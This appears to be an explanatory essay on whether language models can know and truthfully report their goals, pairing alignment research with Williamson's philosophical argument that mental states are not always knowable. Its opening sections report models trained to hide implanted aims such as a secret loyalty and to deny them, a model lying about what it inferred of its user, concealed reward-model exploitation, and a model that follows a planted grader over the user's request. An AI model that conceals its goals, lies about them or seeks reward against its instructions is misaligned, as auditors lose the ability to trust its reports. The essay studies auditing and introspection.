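# Whether an AI model can reliably know and report its own goals

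## What does it mean for a model to know and report its goals?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. People now use these models to write programs, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A model can also give self-reports, which are answers to questions about itself, such as what it is trying to do, how sure it is, or how it would act if nobody were checking. Working out whether to trust these reports requires both experiments and philosophy, because it depends on what a goal is and what it takes to know one.

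Developers want self-reports because watching a model act leaves large gaps. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) points out that behavioural tests cover only a few of the situations a model will meet in use. The gaps are widest for long tasks in which the model uses tools or deals with several parties, because these tasks are expensive to stage and hard to measure. If a model could report its aims reliably, an auditor could ask it about situations that nobody had tested.

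### A model that answers no

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for auditors to practise on. Each plays a fictitious assistant and has one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a foreign power. The researchers then trained the models not to disclose the behaviour. If an auditor asks one of them whether it has a hidden objective and it answers no, the researchers know the answer is false because they implanted the behaviour. With an ordinary model, nobody knows the correct answer, and a false "no" can have several causes.

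A model may know its goal and lie about it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to treat its user as a woman and to hide that it did so. When a user asked it to translate a few sentences about a trip to the bakery into French, the model used the feminine forms *allée* and *contente*. When the user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it replied that it had no information. In its written reasoning, which the researchers could read, the model wrote that it knew and that it should deny knowing.

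A model's report of its goals may be mistaken. Cooney and colleagues think it likely that a developer could train a model to have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it, even if the model were honest.

There may also be no definite answer to what a model's goals are. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that attributing beliefs and goals to current language models is hard and may be underdetermined, meaning that all the evidence anyone could collect might still fit more than one attribution.

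Or the "no" may be little more than a habit of speech. Assistants usually say that they have no hidden aims, and a model can say this whatever is going on inside it. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour are largely generic. Training can also make denial a reflex. Many of the PRISM-4 models confessed readily before they were trained to stay silent, and Sheshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were aware of their behaviours. Cooney and colleagues are more doubtful. They surveyed seven families of such models and, for most families, found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

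If a model misreports its goals because it is lying, rewarding it for honesty might stop the lying. But the reward cannot give the model access to facts about its goals that it lacks, or create a definite answer where there isn't one.

### How developers train a model

A neural network starts with random weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the training that follows as a pipeline in which each phase may use new data and a new measure of success.

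In the first phase, pretraining, the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the weights so that it predicts each token from those before it. Pretraining maximises the sum Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ), where uᵢ is the next token, k is the number of earlier tokens in view and Θ stands for the weights. The resulting model can continue any text but is not yet a very good assistant. In the next phase, fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. Fine-tuning also gives the model its way of speaking, including how it speaks about itself.

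In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and an automated grader scores them. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. For mathematics or programming, it may instead check whether the answer is correct, for example by running the program.

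A few more terms recur in the experiments. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training, which lets researchers compare earlier and later versions. Activations are the numbers the network computes, layer by layer, while processing a particular input. Unlike the weights, they change from one conversation to the next. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed.

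A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known trait so that they can test methods of detecting it. Sheshadri and colleagues built the PRISM-4 models as model organisms. They first trained an adapter on Llama 3.3 70B to instil the behaviour, using 6,000 sample conversations for some models, half of them showing the behaviour, and 40,000 invented documents describing PRISM-4 as behaving that way for others. With that adapter frozen, they trained a second one to stop the model from confessing to the behaviour, then added the two sets of weights together.

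### Four things that people call a goal

Developers choose a measure of success, and training adjusts the network's weights to improve on that measure. Nobody writes a goal directly into the network. Here, a goal is whatever in a trained system steers its choices towards an outcome across many situations, and a system can have one to a greater or lesser degree. People use the word "goal" for four different things.

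One meaning of a model's "goal" is the objective that developers trained it on. This objective is part of the training process, and a model can score well on it while having learned something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a video game agent for collecting a coin, but the agent learned to run to the right. Running right led to the coin in the training levels, so the agent's score didn't reveal the difference.

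People also use "goal" to mean the disposition that a model's choices reveal. Economists have long separated stated preferences, which people profess, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices, and *Alignment Revisited (2025)* applies the distinction to language models. Inferring a goal from choices has limits, because a model may fail at something for lack of ability, or behave well for reasons that nobody intended. Højmark and colleagues study reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeker and a model with the intended goal behave identically. Reward-seeking is also a matter of degree and varies with the setting, so the question "do you seek reward?" has no simple yes-or-no answer. A model may pay no attention to graders in ordinary chat and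 reason about them at length in a programming task.

Even in a small experiment, a model's goals can be hard to infer from its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model walk through a grid to a marked square. In one version they placed a key in the grid but no door, so the key was useless. The model reached the square in nearly every run, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. The path alone does not show whether the key was a weak kind of goal or a distraction.

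In the third sense, a "goal" is an internal representation that steers the model. Arghal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's activations and recovered a coarse map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the target square. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. Still, they write that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither behaviour nor internal probes give an objective measure of goal-directedness, because behavioural measures depend on a prior definition of goals and agents, and probes depend on an interpretation of the internal states. On this view, researchers measure how well a formal description fits the system. This is a fair warning about the word "goal", but some descriptions still fit better than others, and researchers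 can check the fit with some precision when they have fixed the target in advance.

The fourth sense is the values a model professes, which is to say what it answers when someone asks.

All four appear in an experiment by Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained a model to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, is choosing a washing machine, and five attributes, including noise and price, count for or against each machine. The researchers drew the five weights at random, so the model couldn't guess them from common sense. The training data contained only pairs of machines and the right choice for each pair, never the weights. The utility of a machine x is U(x) = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − aᵢᵐⁱⁿ)/(aᵢᵐᵃˣ − aᵢᵐⁱⁿ), where xᵢ is its value on attribute i, aᵢᵐⁱⁿ and aᵢᵐᵃˣ are the ends of that attribute's range, and pᵢ is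 the attribute's weight.

The training objective is a list of weights, p. The researchers estimated a second list, the weights the model was actually using, from its choices. They obtained a third list by asking the model, in separate conversations, to state the weights as numbers. At checkpoint 1000, the estimated weights already matched the trained weights well, with a correlation of 0.82, but the stated weights correlated with the estimated weights at only about 0.25. By checkpoint 3000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything.

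They then looked for the internal representation by training more adapters, each for a single new character, on top of the two checkpoints. In the models that reported badly, the added weights that mattered most for choosing were around layer 49, and those that mattered most for reporting were around layer 38. In the models that reported well, both were around layer 38. So a model can act on a preference using one part of the network and report it using another. The preferences here belong to fictional characters and can be described with five numbers, but a goal such as loyalty to a government will not be so simple.

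An auditor who asks about a hidden objective is asking about the disposition and whatever inside the model sustains it. It can still be unclear how much a full answer would have to include. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined a model organism that earlier researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this. The model had 52 habits, all serving that aim. Across 100 questions, it reported two of them. With an adapter that Shenoy and colleagues had trained to make models describe their own learned behaviour, it reported 16. It never stated that it was trying to score well with reward models. Perhaps the concealment training still kept it from reporting the aim, or perhaps the network contains only the habits and no single state that corresponds to the aim.

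### Belief, knowledge, reliability and honesty

Calling the answer a lie makes a claim about what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition of belief as the answer a model gives to a factual question when nothing pressures it to deceive, provided that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. A model lies when it states something other than its belief to get someone to accept the statement as true. The paper also distinguishes honesty, which is whether a model's statements match its beliefs, from accuracy, which is whether its beliefs match the facts.

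Accuracy and honesty don't always go together. Among 27 models that Ren and colleagues compared, accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). A model can also be honest but wrong, for example if it believes and says that it treats all users alike but gives one group much kinder feedback than everyone else.

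Asking a neutral question works well for finding out what a model believes about, say, a country's poverty rate. It works less well for goals, because a neutral question about a goal is itself a request for a self-report, and the self-report is what is in doubt. Some experiments avoid this difficulty by writing the hidden objective into the model's instructions. *Spilling the Beans (2025)* gives the model its objective this way, has the model carry it out, and then questions the model about it. Because the model can read the objective in its instructions, such a test mostly measures whether it is willing to disclose it. When training has spread a goal through the weights, the model must also find out what the goal is.

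Knowledge requires more than a true belief. Someone who is confident for no reason that a coin will land tails, and turns out to be right, made a lucky guess and did not know. The traditional analysis therefore adds that the belief must be justified, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) reports that few epistemologists now think this is enough, and that no analysis is widely accepted. In one family of theories, whether a belief is knowledge depends on the process that produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* lists Frank Ramsey as a forerunner of these theories. In work published posthumously in 1931, he held that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and produced by a reliable process. This kind of theory is easier to apply to a neural network because it depends on how often a process gets things right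 rather than on what the network might experience.

However, a process that is reliable over many cases may not produce knowledge in a particular case. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henry drives through a county full of fake barns, façades that look real from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn and correctly thinks it is a barn. His eyesight is as good as ever, yet it is very plausible that he does not know it is a barn, because he is right only by luck. Almost anywhere else along that road, the same thought would have been false.

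A model that usually predicts its own behavior correctly may still be right only by luck in some cases. For example, a model might correctly predict 95% of the time whether it will carry out a request. If it is nearly always right when its inclination is strong but no better than chance when its inclination is evenly balanced, then its correct predictions in the balanced cases are luck. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued that no amount of care removes every case of this sort, because a mind can be in a state without being able to know that it is in that state.

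### Faithful and grounded reports

A self-report can also be right by luck if something other than the state it describes caused it. Atkinson and colleagues call a report faithful if it matches what the model does, and grounded if the state or process it describes caused it. They use the word "introspection" only for reports that are both.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a simple example of a true report without grounding. A model may describe itself as "a transformer-based language model". The description is correct, but the model gives it because its training included that sentence, not because it inspected its own architecture. Training text is full of people describing their thoughts and motives, so a model can learn from it to sound introspective. Lindsey also requires that the causal route from the state to the report be internal. If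 a model rereads its own odd answers and concludes that something has altered its behaviour, the inference is sensible, but the model has made it as an outside observer might, without consulting the state itself.

Grounding does not guarantee truth either. A fuel gauge that always reads a quarter too high responds to the fuel in the tank but is still always wrong. A model's account of its goal might likewise depend on the goal and still make it sound better than it is.

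An auditor might ask two copies of a model whether they have a hidden objective, after researchers have implanted a secret loyalty in only one. Both say no. The unaltered copy's answer is true, and it is also faithful if that copy never acts on a hidden aim. But the copy with the loyalty gave the same answer, so the loyalty made no difference to the report and the auditor learned nothing from it. Researchers can test whether a report is grounded by changing the internal state and checking whether the report changes with it. They can do this for five numbers about washing machines because they can find the relevant weights. For most of the goals that worry auditors, nobody yet knows which state to change.

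## Why can a mind be in a state without being able to know it?

In chapter 4 of *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson argues that a person can be in almost any mental state, even one as simple as feeling cold, without being able to know it, however closely she attends to her own mind. If he is right, even an honest person can't always say what state she is in.

Williamson calls a condition luminous if, whenever it obtains, one is in a position to know that it does. Many conditions are obviously not luminous, such as having more than 150,000 hairs on one's head, an example from Duncan's *What It's Like To Have a Cognitive Home*. Pain and cold look like better candidates, because attending to them seems to be enough to know that one feels them. Someone is in a position to know something if no obstacle prevents her from knowing it, so she will know it if she does what she can to find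 out. A man too distracted to notice his headache is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that pain is luminous, because he would know about the headache if he attended to it.

### The cold morning

Williamson imagines someone who wakes at dawn feeling freezing cold and feels hot by noon, warming so gradually that she notices no change from one millisecond to the next. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so if she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it.

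If dawn is at six o'clock, the morning lasts 21.6 million milliseconds. Number the moments from 0 at dawn to 21,600,000 at noon. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out the argument as four premises that cannot all be true:

- Luminosity: if she feels cold at moment i, she knows at moment i that she feels cold.
- Margin for error: if she knows at moment i that she feels cold, she still feels cold at moment i + 1.
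- Cold at dawn: she feels cold at moment 0.
- Not cold at noon: she does not feel cold at moment 21,600,000.

She feels cold at moment 0, so by luminosity she knows at moment 0 that she feels cold. By margin for error, she then feels cold at moment 1. The same two steps show that she feels cold at moment 2, and each further round moves the conclusion one millisecond later. 21.6 million rounds lead to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts the last premise.

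By stipulation, she is cold at dawn and not cold at noon, so we must reject either luminosity or margin for error. One might also doubt that anyone can make up her mind within a millisecond. Berker answers in *Luminosity Regained* that we can put more time between the moments without changing their number. The process then takes longer than a morning, but the argument is the same.

Suppose that feeling cold ends sharply, and let k be the last moment at which she feels cold. If margin for error is true, luminosity fails at k. If she knew at k that she felt cold, margin for error would require her still to feel cold at k + 1, and she doesn't. So at k she feels cold without knowing it. Trying harder would not help, because she is already attending as closely as she can.

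### Where the margin for error comes from

Many people who meet the argument find margin for error obvious, but Berker warns against relying on this. A reader who finds luminosity more obvious can use the same argument to reject margin for error instead. Intuitions about tiny differences are also untrustworthy. Most people feel that losing a single hair cannot make a man bald, but applying that idea repeatedly implies that a man who has lost all his hair is not bald.

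Williamson supports the premise with a requirement that epistemologists call safety, which is unrelated to AI safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, and only safe beliefs count as knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa are the foremost defenders of this requirement. Safety explains why the driver among the fake barns does not know that he is looking at a barn. In another case, from Srinivasan, someone looks through a window and correctly believes that it is raining, but a prankster has put up a screen outside showing a film of rain. She doesn't know that it is raining, because the rain could easily have stopped and she would still have believed it was raining.

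More exactly, a person knows that p only if p is true in every sufficiently similar case in which she believes that p. As Berker points out, this condition is weaker than a margin for error, because it allows similar cases in which p is false as long as she doesn't believe p in them. The woman might stop believing that she feels cold in the same millisecond that she stops feeling cold. She would then have no false belief at moment k + 1, and her belief at moment k may be safe, judging only by the facts of that morning.

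A stronger requirement would close this gap. Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, calls "content-safety" the principle that what one believes must be true in all similar cases, including those in which one does not believe it. But this is a poor account of knowledge. Berker imagines looking at a tree and believing that one sees a green leaf. The leaf could easily have been brown or already fallen, and then one would not have held that belief. If those cases count as similar, content-safety implies that nobody knows she is seeing a green leaf. Content-safety is also too weak for arithmetic. Weatherson's Mr Davis guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438. The sum could not have come out differently, so what he believes is true in every similar case, but he does not know it because he is only guessing.

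Another way to close the gap is to assume that if the woman believes at one moment that she feels cold, she believes it at the next moment too. Berker shows that this assumption fails too, because she believes it at dawn, and applying the assumption 21.6 million times would have her still believing it at noon. Safety needs another premise to yield a margin for error, and that premise must not lead to such a result.

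### Dispositions to believe

Srinivasan bases this premise on how people form beliefs. Whether a belief is safe depends partly on similar cases that never happen. Even if the woman stops believing at exactly the right millisecond, it matters whether she could easily have gone on believing for a moment longer.

Srinivasan's disposition premise is that someone who believes she is in a certain state would have some disposition to believe it in any very similar condition. In her example, someone looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes that it holds a lot of marbles. If she then sees a jar of 999 marbles at a similar distance and in similar light, she is disposed to believe that this jar holds a lot of marbles too. She may not form the belief, perhaps because she is thinking about something else, but she easily could.

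To see how this supports margin for error, suppose the woman knows at moment k, the last cold moment, that she feels cold. Then she believes it. Her condition at moment k + 1 is almost exactly the same, so she still has some disposition then to believe that she feels cold. Hence there is a possible case, very similar to her actual case at k, in which her sensations are just as they are at k + 1 and she believes that she feels cold. That belief is false, so by the safety requirement she did not know at k that she felt cold. She can therefore know at one moment that she feels cold only if she still feels cold at the next, which is the margin for error principle.

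Someone who accepts safety but wants to keep luminosity now has to claim that, at the first moment the woman doesn't feel cold, she has no disposition at all to believe that she does. Yet she believed this a millisecond earlier, and almost nothing has changed since. Srinivasan thinks it implausible that people are like this.

One weak point in the repair is that someone can be disposed to believe something without there being a similar case in which they do believe it. Srinivasan mentions the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal. People who know about the illusion may still be somewhat disposed to believe that the lines differ, yet there may be no similar case in which they do believe it. She sets such cases aside as unusual, which seems fair for the cold morning, because the woman has no special knowledge that would stop her from believing what she is disposed to believe.

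Berker objects that applying the modified premise repeatedly leads to the possibility of a person who feels as hot as if she were at the centre of the sun but believes that she feels cold. He doubts that such a person is possible. Srinivasan replies that she might be, for example if someone had manipulated her for a long time or if a philosophical theory had led her to distrust her own feelings. Because many small differences add up, such a case would differ greatly from the cold morning, and so would have no bearing on what people know on ordinary mornings.

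Vanrie (2020) bases an objection on this same fact about small differences in *Some Problems with the Anti‐Luminosity‐Argument*. He argues that the version of the argument that uses outright belief depends on a hidden and false assumption that if one case is sufficiently similar to a second, and the second to a third, then the first is sufficiently similar to the third. The argument may rely on this assumption when it moves from the woman's disposition at k + 1 to a false belief close to her situation at k. Her disposition suggests a possible false belief close to her situation at k + 1, but safety at k concerns only what is close to k. One could answer that k and k + 1 are a millisecond apart, so nearly everything close to one is close to the other. Vanrie argues that some natural repairs fail, and he concludes that nobody has yet presented a successful version of the argument. The objection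 is a real one, but it would rescue luminosity on the cold morning only if all the woman's possible mistakes fell in the narrow range of cases close enough to k + 1 but not quite close enough to k, and nothing about people suggests that they do.

### Almost believing

Williamson's main defence of margin for error uses degrees of confidence. At moment k the woman is confident enough to count as believing that she feels cold. At k + 1 she is almost as confident that she feels cold, but she no longer does. So she would have had most of her confidence at moment k even if her belief had been false. The underlying principle, as Goldstein and Waxman state it in *Losing confidence in luminosity*, is that if someone knows that p, then p is true in any nearby scenario in which she has a similar level of confidence in p. Williamson needs this version to answer philosophers who hold that feeling cold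 consists partly in believing that one feels cold, since on their view nobody can have that belief falsely.

Berker thinks the principle is too strict. He measures feelings of cold in an invented unit, the freezon. The woman is at +50 freezons at dawn and −50 at noon, and her confidence that she feels cold falls in proportion from 1 to 0. She counts as feeling cold above 30 freezons, and as believing it when her confidence is above 0.8. If she warms at a steady rate, the feeling and the belief both end at 7:12, so she never has a false belief about whether she feels cold. But the principle implies that just before 7:12 she doesn't know that she feels cold, because just afterwards she is still nearly 80% confident of something false. Berker compares her to a warning light that turns red when a room gets too hot. No real light changes colour in an instant, but people still rightly call such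 lights reliable.

Srinivasan answers with the example of Henrietta, who watches glasses drain. Henrietta believes that a glass is at least half empty when her confidence reaches 80%, which happens exactly when the glass becomes half empty. A moment earlier, she is 79% confident and the claim is still false. Confidence, in Williamson's sense, is a person's willingness to rely on a claim when deciding what to do. If Henrietta had several decisions to make at that earlier moment, she would probably act on the false claim in some of them. Srinivasan concludes that Henrietta still doesn't know that the glass is at least half empty when this has just become true.

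This seems right about Henrietta at the boundary, and it is compatible with Berker's point about the light. The owner of a warning light calls it reliable because she rarely goes wrong by trusting it. She can still be unable to tell whether the room has just passed the limit when the light is halfway between colours. But the principle about confidence is harder to defend than the simpler ban on nearby false beliefs, because it implies that someone can lack knowledge even if her beliefs are never false.

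### A heap paradox?

Williamson's argument resembles an ancient paradox. If a heap of sand is still a heap after losing one grain, then removing grains one at a time leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. The philosopher Wai-hung Wong objects that Williamson's argument relies on the same faulty reasoning. As Srinivasan explains the objection, Wong derives margin for error from two claims. The first is that if the woman knows that she feels cold, she does feel cold, which nobody disputes. The second is that if she feels cold at one moment, she feels cold at the next. Like the claim about the grain of sand, this second claim can be applied repeatedly, and that alone would lead to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon.

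Srinivasan replies that the argument Wong criticizes for margin for error is a bad one, but that Williamson gives a different argument, which rests on safety. The premise also differs from the one about the heap. Weatherson, though he rejects Williamson's conclusion, notes that margin for error begins with what the woman knows and ends with what she feels, so one instance does not lead to the next. If she knows at moment 0 that she feels cold, then she feels cold at moment 1, but the premise allows her to have stopped by moment 2 unless luminosity guarantees that she also knows at moment 1 that she feels cold.

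A good way to test whether margin for error depends on vagueness is to make the vague words precise. Heap paradoxes fail this test. If someone stipulates that a heap has at least 10,000 grains, the claim that one grain never matters is plainly false. Berker reports that Williamson accepts the test and would see a reason to distrust margin for error if it stopped being plausible once the words had exact meanings. Srinivasan supposes that someone counts as being in a state if and only if she has at least 100 units of some feeling, and that she has exactly 100. A tiny loss would take her out of the state, so it is now false that a tiny change never matters. But her belief that she is in the state is as precarious as before, because with very slightly less of the feeling she would be disposed to believe the same thing and would be wrong.

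The difficulty remains even if we draw a sharp line around the state, so it doesn't come from vagueness. A borderline case here is one so close to the boundary that a very similar case lies on the other side. Srinivasan calls these cases "liminal" to distinguish them from cases where a word has no definite application.

*Where Did It Come From?* (Williamson, 2022) gives a physical example of what the woman faces. In a long row of rods arranged by length, nobody can tell any rod from its neighbours by eye, but everybody can tell the first from the last. Each rod has a definite length, and the differences that are too small to see between neighbours add up along the row until they become visible.

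### When it is neither true nor false

The morning might instead have a middle stretch when it is neither true nor false that the woman feels cold. Jonathan Vogel uses this possibility to defend luminosity. On his version of safety, only beliefs that are actually false in similar cases destroy knowledge. If the woman still believes she feels cold just after the last moment when this is definitely true, her later belief is neither true nor false, so she can still know at that last moment that she feels cold.

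Vogel supports this with the example of a baseball umpire who is right about every pitch that a television replay can settle, however close. Occasionally he calls a pitch a ball (a throw outside the batter's target area) when it is too close to call even on replay. Vogel thinks the umpire knows the right call whenever a replay can settle it. Srinivasan disagrees about the closest of these pitches, because the umpire would just as easily have called "ball" on a pitch that was not one. She has some sympathy for a pitcher who complains that such a call was mistaken, and she admits that she and Vogel may simply have different intuitions.

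Another of Vogel's examples counts against his view. An urn contains some perfectly red chips and some that are borderline red. Someone believes that the next chip drawn will be red, and it turns out to be perfectly red. Vogel agrees that she did not know it would be red. But she could have gone wrong only if the chip had been borderline, and then her belief would have been neither true nor false. So it seems that a belief can fall short of knowledge because it would not have been true in a similar case, even if it would not have been false.

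Even if Vogel were right about the umpire, his defence would cover only vague conditions. A state that requires at least 100 units of a feeling has no middle stretch of borderline cases. The philosopher John Hawthorne suggests that one can always know about a condition when it definitely obtains, but precise conditions are a problem for this suggestion too. Merlo explains in *Privileged access without luminosity* that a precise condition definitely obtains whenever it obtains, so the suggestion makes every precise mental condition luminous. Anyone who accepts both the suggestion and Williamson's conclusion has to say that there are no precise mental conditions, apart from trivial ones.

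### Whether knowledge needs safety

A more radical way out is to deny that knowledge has to be safe. Rohrbaugh and Neta do this in *Luminosity and the safety of knowledge*, and several other philosophers have also described what they regard as unsafe knowledge. In a simple case of this kind, a prankster might plan to replace the flowers on a table with silk ones before a party, but oversleep. A guest then looks at the flowers and believes they are real. It is natural to say she knows this, although she would have believed it falsely if the prankster had woken up in time.

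Berker is not convinced by the published examples. Each needs two similar cases, one in which a person knows something and another in which she falsely believes the same thing. In his judgement, either the first person doesn't clearly know or the cases aren't clearly similar enough. Bogardus, in *Knowledge Under Threat*, finds the same mistake in three of the proposals, including Neta and Rohrbaugh's. The mistake is to infer that someone formed a belief unsafely from the fact that she was in danger of error just before she formed it. For example, by the time the guest looks at the flowers, the prankster has already missed his chance. But Bogardus then offers his own counterexample, which he considers successful, so it would be rash to treat safety as a law without exceptions.

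The cold-morning argument requires only that beliefs like the woman's, formed when she barely feels cold, are too much at risk of being false to count as knowledge. It does not require safety to hold without exception. She is still at risk of error when she forms the belief. If she were slightly warmer, it would be false, but she would still be disposed to believe it on almost the same grounds. Someone who accepts an exception to safety elsewhere would still have to explain why this belief should be one.

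### Similar in what respect?

So far the argument has relied on "sufficiently similar" cases without a rule for deciding which cases qualify. Williamson thinks no such rule exists and that judgements about similarity depend partly on judgements about knowledge. Stewart Cohen argues that this makes the argument circular. To decide whether moment k + 1 is similar enough to matter, one may have to decide whether a possible mistake at k + 1 would prevent the woman from knowing at moment k, which is the question margin for error was meant to answer.

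Srinivasan accepts that the two kinds of judgement depend on each other. She thinks this circularity is a problem only for someone already prepared to deny that the two moments are similar, and denying that seems strange when the woman notices no change. Weatherson's position supports this reply, since he opposes the argument but is willing to grant the similarity. A determined defender of luminosity can still resist the argument, but has to deny the similarity to do so.

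In *Disjunctive Luminosity*, Johnson offers a more principled reason for treating the cases as different. He argues that whether a belief is safe should depend only on beliefs with the same basis. Someone who sees that it is raining knows it, even if she might easily have relied on a friend's false report instead. Johnson proposes that the belief that one feels cold is based on the feeling itself. A person who falsely believes that she feels cold has no such feeling, so her belief must have some other basis and cannot make the true belief unsafe.

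This move risks making almost any true belief safe. The driver could say that his belief rested on a real barn, and that a false belief about a façade would have had a different basis. Johnson answers that perception depends on an intermediary that something else can fool, whereas people can express their own states directly, without having to distinguish them from similar ones. That is plausible for someone who cries out that she is in pain, but less so for the woman who has almost stopped feeling cold and is trying to tell whether what she feels still counts as cold. She does seem to be distinguishing one sensation from others very like it, and she could make a mistake, as people do with rods.

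### How far the argument reaches

The argument applies to other conditions besides feeling cold. Duncan quotes Williamson's conjecture that a condition is not luminous if one can move gradually from cases where it holds to cases where it doesn't, while considering it throughout. For example, pain can subside slowly, and a purple patch can fade until it no longer looks purple. Berker adds that two words can gradually stop being synonyms for a speaker, and that it can gradually stop being rational to believe something. Williamson also uses this kind of reasoning to argue that people can know something without being able to know that they know it.

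A condition that holds in every case, or in none, escapes the argument because it has no boundary to be close to. Duncan argues that a more interesting group escapes too. If the woman attends to her sensation and thinks "I feel thus", where "thus" picks out the sensation she is having, she can't be wrong. Once the sensation changes, she no longer has that thought, so she has no false belief in any similar case. Duncan grants that feeling cold and being in pain are not luminous when people classify them with ordinary words. His exception may well be sound, but it is of little use to anyone who has to rely on another person's report. A listener learns nothing from "I feel thus" until the speaker says whether "thus" is cold, and the speaker could be wrong about that.

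The conclusion also depends on the kind of mind. Srinivasan describes a version of Henrietta whose confidence jumps from 0% to 80% at the instant the glass becomes half empty. This Henrietta is never even slightly inclined to believe something false about the glass, so she knows that it is at least half empty whenever it is. A creature whose confidence about its own feelings jumped in the same way could have luminous feelings. Srinivasan thinks the argument applies to human beings and creatures like them, whose dispositions to believe are too coarse to follow every boundary. Whether a particular creature is like this is an empirical question.

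### What remains of self-knowledge

The cold-morning argument shows only that there is at least one moment when the woman feels cold and cannot know it. The total length of such moments depends on how close a case must be to hers to matter. On Berker's scale, with steady warming, she loses one freezon every 3.6 minutes. If cases within five freezons of hers mattered, she would be unable to know that she feels cold for the last 18 minutes before 7:12, but if only cases within a hundredth of a freezon mattered, it would be about two seconds. We would need facts about the woman to tell which figure is closer, or whether both are wrong.

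Philosophers have often drawn larger conclusions from Williamson's argument. Srinivasan writes that if Williamson is right, philosophy should give up the common picture of privileged access to one's own experience, a "Cartesian orthodoxy". Berker thinks Williamson is wrong but agrees about what would follow if he were right. Merlo argues that both overstate the consequences, because privileged access involves both authority and availability. People have authority if their beliefs about their own minds are generally correct, and their mental states are available to them if they can know about those states when they are in them. On Merlo's account, Williamson's argument threatens only one form of availability.

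Authority could even be perfect. Near the boundary, the woman might feel too warm to believe that she feels cold and too cold to believe that she doesn't, and so suspend judgement. She would then have no false beliefs about whether she feels cold at any point in the morning, and every belief she did have about it might be knowledge. She would still feel cold at some moments without being able to know it. So Williamson's argument doesn't show that any beliefs about one's own mind are false. Near the boundary, a person who always answers "I feel cold" or "I don't feel cold" is more likely to be wrong than one who sometimes answers that she can't tell.

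Availability still holds in a looser form. When the woman cannot know that she feels cold, she may still be able to know that she feels barely cold, in the everyday sense that answers the question of how cold she feels. Merlo compares her to the owner of an excellent weather station. When the wind is blowing at 12.43 miles per hour, the owner can know that it is between 12.3 and 12.5. She can't know that it is between 12.4 and 12.6, although it is, because the true speed is too close to the lower limit. She can know about every aspect of the weather, even though she can't know every fact about it. "Barely cold" has boundaries too, and near them the woman will need another description. Merlo suggests that a good enough description may always be available, although no single description is available whenever it is true.

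Other philosophers have proposed simpler limits. Earl Conee suggests that people can know they are in a state when their case is an exemplary one, and Keith DeRose suggests that they can know it when the state is not close to ending. Merlo thinks Conee's limit rules out too much, since somebody who feels only moderately cold can usually know that she feels cold. DeRose's limit depends on what counts as close. If "close" means close enough to matter for knowledge, the proposal amounts to little more than the claim that people can know they are in a state when they are safe from error about it.

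Merlo also shows that the argument applies in the middle of a state as much as at the boundary between feeling cold and not feeling cold, if the description of the state is precise enough. A more precise description fits a narrower range of cases. When that range is narrower than a person's margin for error, every case in it is close to an edge, so she can hardly ever know that the description is true of her. For instance, she could know at dawn that she is freezing but be unable at any moment of the morning to know that she is at exactly 43.70 freezons.

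Merlo has some sympathy for the view that people can always give a good enough description of every aspect of their minds, but he does not argue for it. He claims only that Williamson's argument does not rule it out. Someone would have to study a particular mind to find out how much of this access it has and how wide its margins are.

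## Does the argument apply to a trained network?

Williamson's argument is about people, and no published work seems to apply it to the goals of a neural network, so applying it there is an inference. The safety requirement needs little change. For anyone who doubts that models have beliefs, it can be stated in terms of answers: a model's answer about itself shows knowledge only if the model could not easily have given a false one. Whether the remaining premises hold depends on how networks behave. A model must be able to go from having a goal to lacking it through very small steps, and it must be disposed to give the same answer about itself in very similar states.

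### Goals that come by degrees

The most direct evidence that a model can have a goal to varying degrees comes from research on reward-seeking in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In a simple example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked a late checkpoint of o3 for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

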